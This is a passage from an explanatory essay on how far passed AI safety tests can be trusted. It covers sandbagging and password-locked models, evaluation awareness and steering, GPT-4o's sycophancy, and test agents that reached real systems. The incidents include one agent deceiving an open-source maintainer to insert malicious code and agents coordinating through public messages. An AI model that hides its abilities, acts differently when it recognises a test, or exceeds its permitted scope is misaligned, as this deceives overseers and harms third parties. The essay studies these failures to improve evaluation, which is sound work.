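| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

The testers classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they wrote that they were confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbagging models. Cedar had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes.

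Oak underperformed only on cybersecurity tasks, and only when the description of its tools used the usual four-space indentation. It performed at full ability when the indentation was two spaces. A tester could have run thousands of cybersecurity tasks without changing the indentation.

This game is too small to give a detection rate or to show that the testers' methods were worse than guessing, since someone tossing a coin for each of the five models would get at most one right 19% of the time. But it does show that several skilled people can spend weeks on a flawed model and still confidently pass it.

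### When one training run can nearly settle the question

In the second phase, the testers caught Cedar by training it on a single correct answer to a test question. Its score rose sharply, and it did better on other questions too. One example can't teach a model a whole subject, so Cedar must already have had the ability.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied this method earlier in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then trained the locked models on good answers to prompts without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter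 answer carries little information.

A little training can distinguish a model that is hiding an ability from one that lacks it, because the score should rise a lot in the first case and hardly move in the second. When Taylor and colleagues trained the two sandbagging models on one example from the relevant test, both recovered fully.

Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters little for claims about dangerous abilities, because evaluators want to know the highest score a model can reach, whatever held it back. If a model still fails after such training, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability than if it merely failed when asked.

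The inference holds only if the examples are good and the model can imitate them. When Greenblatt and colleagues used a weaker model's answers as examples, performance often stayed well below what the password unlocked. They note that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, because those tests used examples from an earlier Claude. Evaluators may have no good examples if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any person.

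In that case, evaluators can reward the model for correct answers instead of showing it correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in code, but it often failed in mathematics because the locked model gave almost no correct answers to reward.

The examples must also come from a task on which the model is hiding something. In the 2024 experiments, training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even when they had different passwords, but training on a subject that had never been locked did little. Taylor and colleagues likewise found that training a model on examples from tasks where it already did its best did not expose it. Training Oak on cybersecurity examples would probably have exposed it, but their testers never had time to do this.

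Greenblatt and colleagues designed the method to reveal abilities that someone could reach with the right prompt. Even a sound result doesn't show what a model could do with better tools or after much more training. There is also little evidence about the method's detection rate. Two successes with two sandbagging models show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is above 22%.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

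These detection rates all come from flaws that researchers planted, and flaws that arise in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant flaws changes a small and readable part of a model, which could make them unusually easy to detect. Greenblatt and colleagues found some support for this in a toy experiment, where very small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards.

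Taylor and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction. Their sandbagging models underperformed out of trained habit, without needing to reason about it, so testers had no plan to read. A model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the testers' efforts.

Detection rates for planted flaws therefore don't set an upper or lower bound on detection rates for natural ones. The fall from 51.3% to 22.2% in *AuditBench* suggests how large the error could be, because only the training method differed. But the experiments are more informative when testers fail, because an audit that often misses planted flaws gives little reason to trust its passes on other models.

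### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Oak's password was a formatting detail. A model's behaviour could also depend on whether it seems to be in a test, which would be more troubling. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test, or behaves as if it did. Researchers measure it through the model's writing, internal calculations and behaviour, and these measures often give conflicting results.

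Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so evaluators can count how often that reasoning mentions a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

Researchers use a probe to look for signs that a model recognises a test but doesn't say so. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, recorded the activations for 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt suggested that the model was talking to a real user and the other suggested an evaluator. The average difference between the paired activations gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is the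 position of its activations along that direction.

In all six open-weight models studied, the best probe ranked a benchmark question as more test-like than a real user's message over 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet a judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to benchmark questions. Within each model, the questions that the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely to make the model mention a test. The fact that a model rarely mentions being tested is therefore weak evidence that it can't tell tests from real use.

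A high probe score is also ambiguous because benchmark questions differ from real messages in length, tidiness and subject, and a model may represent those differences without representing anything about tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that models' apparent ability to tell test transcripts from real ones largely failed when the researchers swapped the formats. Even a neutral rewrite of the questions broke it in 13 of 36 models.

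Spoken awareness of being tested has become more common in newer models. In the system card (the published safety report) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that this awareness is significantly higher than in earlier models, and that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic reports only modest effects on behaviour so far. But Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

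### Raising and lowering awareness

If a model mentions that it is being tested and then behaves well, it may have behaved well because it recognised the test, or a suspicious request may have caused both the remark and the good behaviour. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the model's awareness of the test while keeping the request the same.

The simplest way to make a model aware of a test is to tell it. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, put a sentence before each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. Models then said more often that they were being evaluated, and the bias fell greatly for almost all of them. This shows that the sentence changed behaviour, but not that a model's own suspicion would have the same effect, because the sentence may work as an instruction to be careful.

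In steering, researchers add a pattern to the model's activations, or subtract one, while it runs, without adding any text. Hua, who researches the same problem, explains that Anthropic found patterns for Sonnet 4.5 partly by contrasting statements that a scenario was fictional with statements that it was real. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, when Anthropic suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more.

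A similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic's system card, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* from the newsletter thezvi, offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or reasoning about whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would reason the same way with real users and the test results would carry over.

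When steering subtracts a pattern that carries awareness, it may also remove part of the model's mechanism for refusing requests. Refusals would then fall even if awareness had no influence on them. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this problem in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*.

Feng and colleagues studied individual neurons, each of which contributes one number to the model's calculations. In QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, they identified the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning. They then held 5,000 of these neurons at their ordinary average level. Across this and three other models, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test before the intervention, depending on the model, and at most 1.4% did afterwards.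 Holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

QwQ-32B also refused fewer requests after this change, as earlier steering experiments would predict. But refusals fell even among responses that had never mentioned a test, and the loss of spoken awareness explained only 4% to 10% of the fall. Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention while preserving the part of the neurons' output that pointed towards refusal. The model still hardly ever mentioned tests, but about half of the lost refusals came back, so that half had been lost because the intervention also disrupted the refusal mechanism. The rest of the fall may have come from reduced unspoken awareness or from something else these neurons do.

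This breakdown covers one model and one kind of behaviour, so the shares may differ elsewhere. It is still a good reason to read the system-card experiments cautiously. If a model misbehaves more after steering, part of the increase may come from damage to its safeguards. Finding no change is weak reassurance if steering only stopped the model from saying that it recognised the test, and thezvi's summary of the Opus 4.6 results suggests that unspoken awareness may have changed little.

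Random controls and planted flaws can make steering results more trustworthy. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that steering Llama 3.1 8B in several layers at once changed its results on three tasks, while random patterns of the same size did not. Feng and colleagues describe a positive control by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently in tests. They found that steering made it behave more as it did in deployment, even when the prompt still contained a clue that it was being tested.

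### Tests that share a cue

If a model's behaviour depends on a cue that reveals it is being tested, more tests with the same cue won't show how it behaves without it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general version of this. An evaluation can't distinguish two models with different aims if they produce the same results in it with the same probabilities. When behaviour may depend on signals of being tested, a clean record shows only that the model is one of those that behave well when the signals are present, and these can include models that behave very differently without them.

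In a simple example, Model A always behaves well, while Model B misbehaves in 20% of trials when the cue is absent but never when it is present. If every test contains the cue, both models pass every time, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many tests the evaluators run. Only tests without the cue can distinguish the models, and Model B has a 1.2% chance of passing 20 of them in a row.

The theorem resembles the one on undetectable backdoors by Goldwasser and colleagues, but instead of relying on cryptography, it assumes that the evaluation never reproduces the conditions in which the two models differ. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when it didn't. This shows that such models are possible, but not that they are common. He accepts that behavioural tests can still find failures and measure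 behaviour under stated conditions. That is often enough for a company that wants to know what its agent will do, rather than what the agent's aims are.

Anthropic met this problem when it tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios meant to tempt a model into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a financial crime. Anthropic did not report the full results, and Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes its explanation. The scenarios were many similar variants of three basic ones, and the model often said that it recognised all three as tests. Anthropic therefore assumed that the model had recognised most of the variants too, including those where it did not say so.

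Evaluators have to vary the cue itself. One way is to remove it by making tests more like real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* says that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would probably not give confidence about how it behaves in the real world. It calls developing realistic tests for high-stakes misbehaviour a central but solvable problem.

The test procedure can introduce cues of its own. To put a model in a rare situation, evaluators often write part of its side of the conversation, as in prefilling. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models can distinguish such text from their own earlier output better than chance. It recommends that evaluators measure and control for this ability. They could, for example, compare results from conversations containing inserted text with results from conversations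 in which the model reached the situation by itself.

For the invoice agent, a tester could run the same jobs on the practice computer and on an isolated copy of an employee's real machine, with its clutter and old files. If the agent misbehaves more often on the copy, its good behaviour on the practice computer is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary work, even if it never mentions a test. If it behaves the same on both, the tester has ruled out a large effect from those differences, but the agent may still respond to a cue that both machines share, such as no colleagues moving files while it works.

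## Passed tests compared with behaviour in real use

People can also check a passed test result against the system's later behaviour. Developers rarely publish enough information for this, but in a few cases outsiders can compare the two and work out which background assumption was false.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

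OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update before release. OpenAI scored it on fixed question sets covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, ran safety evaluations that mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and tried it on a small number of real users. Results on the fixed tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to it said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

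None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The user trial could not make up for this, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose a flattering update would please the trial users 90% of the time and a more candid one 60% of the time. A successful trial then multiplies the odds that the update flatters by 1.5. It was wrong to assume that the users, who were judging the update, would recognise the unwanted behaviour, and they may have rewarded it.

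OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial on their own but together made the model more prone to flattery. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another training signal that had limited sycophancy. Testing each change alone could not have revealed such an interaction. OpenAI also tested the combined model, but did not measure sycophancy.

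OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and promised to block releases over testers' impressions even when user trials look good. This seems sensible, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight to give those doubts.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests because they behaved differently during the tests than on the road. US regulators tested cars in a laboratory, running them on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University published measurements from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Depending on the route, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times. Both cars met the limit on the rollers. The third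 car, a BMW, mostly met it on the road as well, so road driving alone could not explain the excess.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in some Volkswagens detected the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full emission controls only then. The cars therefore behaved differently on the road, and repeating the official test could not have revealed this.

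After Volkswagen recalled cars to correct their emissions, California's regulator repeatedly ran one part of the standard test schedule in the laboratory and found that the controls still failed to keep nitrogen oxides in check. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive software deliberately, but a language model might learn to respond to signs of a test without anyone intending it.

### Isolated tests that were connected to the internet

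In July 2026, Anthropic found that some of its cybersecurity tests had not taken place under the conditions it had assumed. It reviewed 141,006 of its own runs because OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

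Each test measured the model's ability to break into a machine on an invented network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but it could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the error had gone unnoticed for about three months.

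The false assumption that the set-up was as described makes the models' behaviour hard to interpret. Attacking a real company is harmful, but a model that believes the company is part of an exercise is doing what the testers asked. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also says that one model, Mythos 5, went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

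The models behaved differently once they saw evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and continued each time. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario, and the newest stopped in a single run, which would not be surprising even for a model that usually continued.

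Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it can. The total pools different models and tasks, and many runs may have given the model no reason to look beyond the invented network. The review may also have missed some incidents, and Anthropic gives no detection rate for it.

### AISI's 122 runs with live internet access

In its July 2026 tests, which produced 19 unsanctioned actions, AISI intentionally gave the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed it to download tools, and that AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. AISI was using seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one.

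| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI's general security monitoring, which was not designed to watch the test, flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began.

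Most runs were clean, so a smaller test could easily have missed the problem. If Mythos 5's true rate is 9 in 43, or 21%, five independent runs would all be clean 31% of the time. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence. They averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs rule out only failure rates above 28%, so any one of them could be as prone to such actions as Mythos 5.

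Even these calculations are too simple, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used some of this material. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The nine affected runs of Mythos 5 may therefore provide much less information than nine independent failures would.

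AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable. It had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training did not need such instructions. Earlier models' good behaviour supports a claim about a new model only if the new model behaves like them.

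In a number of runs, a mistake in the set-up instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task within the permitted scope. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also acted without permission in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and says it cannot estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

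Developers often respond to an incident by building a test for it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI created one that checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In AISI's later simulation of supply-chain attacks, Astra went beyond the permitted scope more often than Sol. The tests differ in many ways, so the results do not contradict each other, but Astra's perfect score clearly did not extend to AISI's conditions. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

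### Why these cases give no error rate

Cases like these can't show how often a passed test misleads, since they became public because something went wrong. Developers have little reason to write a detailed report about an update that passed its tests and then behaved as expected, so nobody knows whether these four misleading passes were among ten passes or ten thousand.

The count of failures is also incomplete. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and it had not yet reached the third organisation. Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI reported one, and AISI is now searching its past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed. GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice because so many people saw it within days. If an update made a model give slightly worse advice on an uncommon illness, users might never connect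 the harm with the update.

The cases show that particular assumptions can fail, even at organisations with experienced testers. To estimate how often they fail, someone would have to record predictions for many behaviours before seeing the results and publish every outcome, including the unsurprising ones.

### Tests built from real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to forecast a new model's behaviour in real use. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A model judge then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or producing hateful content. The share of bad replies was the forecast, which the researchers checked after release by applying the same judge to the new model's real conversations.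 They used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series.

They compared these forecasts with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The table shows some of the test results beside the rates in real use.

| Kind of content | Measure | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Unsafe on difficult prompts | 29.4% | 19.0% | 21.0% |
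| Harassment | Unsafe per 100,000 real replies | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | Unsafe on difficult prompts | 6.6% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Sexual content | Unsafe per 100,000 real replies | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | Unsafe on difficult prompts | 16.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | Unsafe per 100,000 real replies | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | Unsafe on difficult prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
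| Extremism | Unsafe per 100,000 real replies | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult test prompts don't represent ordinary use, so they should be far higher than the rates in real use. The two rates rose and fell together for harassment. For sexual content, the test score improved between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 while the rate in real use rose by two thirds. On extremism, GPT-5.2 Thinking got a perfect score of 1.000 in OpenAI's test before its release. GPT-5.4 also produced no unsafe answers on that test, but its rate in real use was more than five times as high as GPT-5.2's.

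Across nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these and the difficult prompts predicted 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where their score stayed at zero and so could not show any change. For a typical category, the real rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed system prompts in the meantime.

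The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, which assumes that a new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the researchers found no evidence that the simulation was more accurate overall. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. An evaluator doesn't know beforehand which categories will change, so the simulation is probably most useful as a warning that some rates may have changed.

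These forecasts were an imperfect trial of the method. The researchers registered a first set before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they replaced it with forecasts from an improved version of the method. They later corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing the forecasts with. They published the results of all three stages, which show that the advantage over the difficult prompts was smaller after the corrections.

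The largest forecasting error concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.2 had done this 11 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled to 35.2. A developer relying on the forecast would have been wrongly reassured.

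To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The results still differed from its real behaviour, so the simulation software did not reproduce the real service closely enough. The researchers estimate that perfect software would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. Using real conversations helped to make the inputs representative, but the results still depended on how well the software reproduced the service. It also seems to have removed most signs of a test. A model asked to spot evaluations flagged about 5% of both real and simulated conversations, compared with at least 98.9% of the examples from each group of conventional tests.

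To make simulations of agents more realistic, the researchers ran an experiment on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A second model imitated the tools' responses using the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of earlier responses and read-only access to some services. A judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without this help for the second model, the judge chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. The invoice company could try something similar by keeping copies of its folders and rerunning last month's jobs before it switches to a new model.

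Outside evaluators usually can't see private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. They had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of these chats, then used the replies to predict how often the models misbehaved in real use. The predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates in 95% of cases. That is loose but informative, because the real rates ranged from a few in a hundred thousand to far higher. WildChat contains little agentic work, and for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

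Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. For 11 models, the order almost matched a published ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, although Petri is designed to find grave misbehaviour and most of the WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. Everyday failures may predict grave ones, or Petri's overall scores may depend mainly on everyday failures, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about grave risks. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

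Past conversations can't show how a model will handle requests that people will make only once it has new abilities. Even very large samples can also miss rare failures. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing one. OpenAI's researchers suggest oversampling riskier conversations and correcting the estimate to account for this, but they have not yet tested that approach.

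## Single evaluations used to settle a safety question

Developers and governments usually have to act before anyone knows how a model behaves in real use, and they sometimes base their decisions on one evaluation or one kind of evaluation. Whether that is reasonable depends on the claim the evaluation is used to support and on background assumptions that have to come from elsewhere.

### A completed attack as proof of ability

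AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether an AI agent can carry out a long cyberattack by itself. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take people about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database through steps such as exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

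A single completion would have been enough to show that the model can do this. The seven failures affect only the estimate of how often it succeeds, which is between 7% and 65% with 95% confidence. That range is wide, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If the true rate is 30%, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

The network had no active defenders, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already has access, and says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Proving that a model has an ability also doesn't establish how much harm will follow. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not lead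 to a catastrophe.

Earlier models' failures had not proved that they were unable to finish the attack. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16 steps on average and never finished in ten attempts. But a model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten times in a row in 5% of cases. Some older models had only five attempts at the full budget of 100 million tokens, the text fragments that a model reads and writes. By the same 5% standard, five failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%.

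The token budget can also change a test's result. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a separate set of shorter tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks but fell short on the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth task on every attempt.

Mythos Preview also failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which involves technology that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial part, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial technology. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

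The newer version's three successes do not prove that the first version could have finished, because the two versions have different trained weights. They are also only weak evidence that the first version was less able. If both versions had ten attempts and were equally able, all three successes would go to the newer one by chance about one time in ten. The newer version also did better on The Last Ones, finishing in 6 of 10 attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely.

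### The inability argument, premise by premise

A developer who wants to show that a model cannot cause some harm needs more evidence than one failed attempt by the model. The usual approach is an inability argument, which infers that a model cannot do a more harmful task because it failed at an easier one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such an argument but does not claim that it would be sufficient or sound. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops one in detail for cyberattacks.

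The developer starts by listing the easiest ways in which the model could contribute to serious harm. In the template's example, the model helps a technical person without security expertise find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure at the level of a security apprentice. Evaluators can't test this on real infrastructure, so they use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. If the model cannot raise a non-expert's performance to the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that it is unlikely to enable more sophisticated attacks.

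The argument depends on at least six premises.

| Premise | Support that Goemans and colleagues propose | How the premise could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has found the easiest routes to serious harm | Published risk research, outside review | Governments may keep some attack methods secret |
| The developer can handle new kinds of attack after release | Monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case, a way to withdraw the model | Harm may spread faster than the developer reacts, and withdrawal costs money |
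| The puzzles predict success in real attacks | Experiments, expert opinion | The developer may choose tasks that the model does badly |
| The pass mark matches a real apprentice's skill | Tests of people working without the model | Volunteers may lack an attacker's motives and constraints |
| The evaluators brought out the model's full ability | Better prompts and tools, further training | Attackers may have better training data or undisclosed methods |
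| The model did not underperform on purpose | Training on correct answers | The examples may be poor, or the training may not generalise |

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because tasks that are harder for people may not be harder for models. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. Failure at an easy task rules out success at a harder one only if the harder task requires the easy one. Even then, someone else may do the easy task. Mythos Preview could not finish the Cooling Tower simulation because it failed in the ordinary part, but a human attacker could do that part and leave the industrial part to the model.

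Goemans and colleagues say that when the concern is the most capable attackers, evaluators should keep improving their prompts, tools and training until the gains diminish, and ideally until no known method would predictably yield a large gain. AISI expected scores on its simulated networks to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. By this standard, its evaluators would have to use more tokens, or the developer would have to set the pass mark low enough to allow for the ability they had not yet seen.

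In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that current models could underperform deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do so undetected when testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors. This does not show that Astra ever underperforms without such pressure, and training on correct answers might still reveal the hidden ability. But a developer now has to provide evidence for the premise that deliberate underperformance is unlikely.

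Goemans and colleagues also assume some claims without evidence, including that they have identified every relevant feature of the puzzles and every important reason why a test might underestimate a model. Duhem's second objection, that the list of alternatives may be incomplete, therefore applies within the safety case. They acknowledge the problem and ask how many evaluation set-ups are enough, but don't propose a number.

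They also suggest assigning a probability to each claim. If the six premises were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 74%. If any premise were false, the developer would lose the reason for calling the model safe, though that would not make the model dangerous.

The argument is strongest when a model falls far short of the pass mark, because moderate errors in the premises then don't change the conclusion. AISI says that two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time. A developer can no longer plausibly argue that a model like this is too weak to help a non-expert with cyberattacks, and has to rely on safeguards or the model's behaviour instead.

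### A trial with 153 novices

A model's answers to test questions don't show how much it would help a person carry out a task. To measure this, researchers can assign people at random to work with or without the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind for laboratory work that could also serve harmful ends. In the trial, 76 novices had access to the internet alone, and 77 also had access to leading language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

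This was a much better test than a comparison of volunteers who chose whether to use a model. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers had also registered the main outcome, completion of three core tasks, in advance. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them.

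So few novices finished that the trial cannot establish that language models gave them no help. The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. That ratio, 2.15, lies inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out a relative effect as large as the one they had assumed. They calculate that, with so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

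Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They devised this analysis after the trial because completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people reached the step with language models than without them. The group with language models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

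Whether the trial settles the question depends on how large an effect would matter. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers choose that size in advance, for example a fivefold increase, and then check whether the data rule it out, instead of reporting "no significant difference". On the main outcome, the trial's data rule out a fivefold increase but not a doubling. The trial could therefore reassure a regulator concerned about a fivefold increase but leave the question open for one concerned about a doubling.

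The result also applies only to the models the participants used, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in its last week. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers do not explain the small effect. The participants' inexperience might explain it, since they had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for help. On the other hand, the trial did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

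### Precautions based on "cannot rule out"

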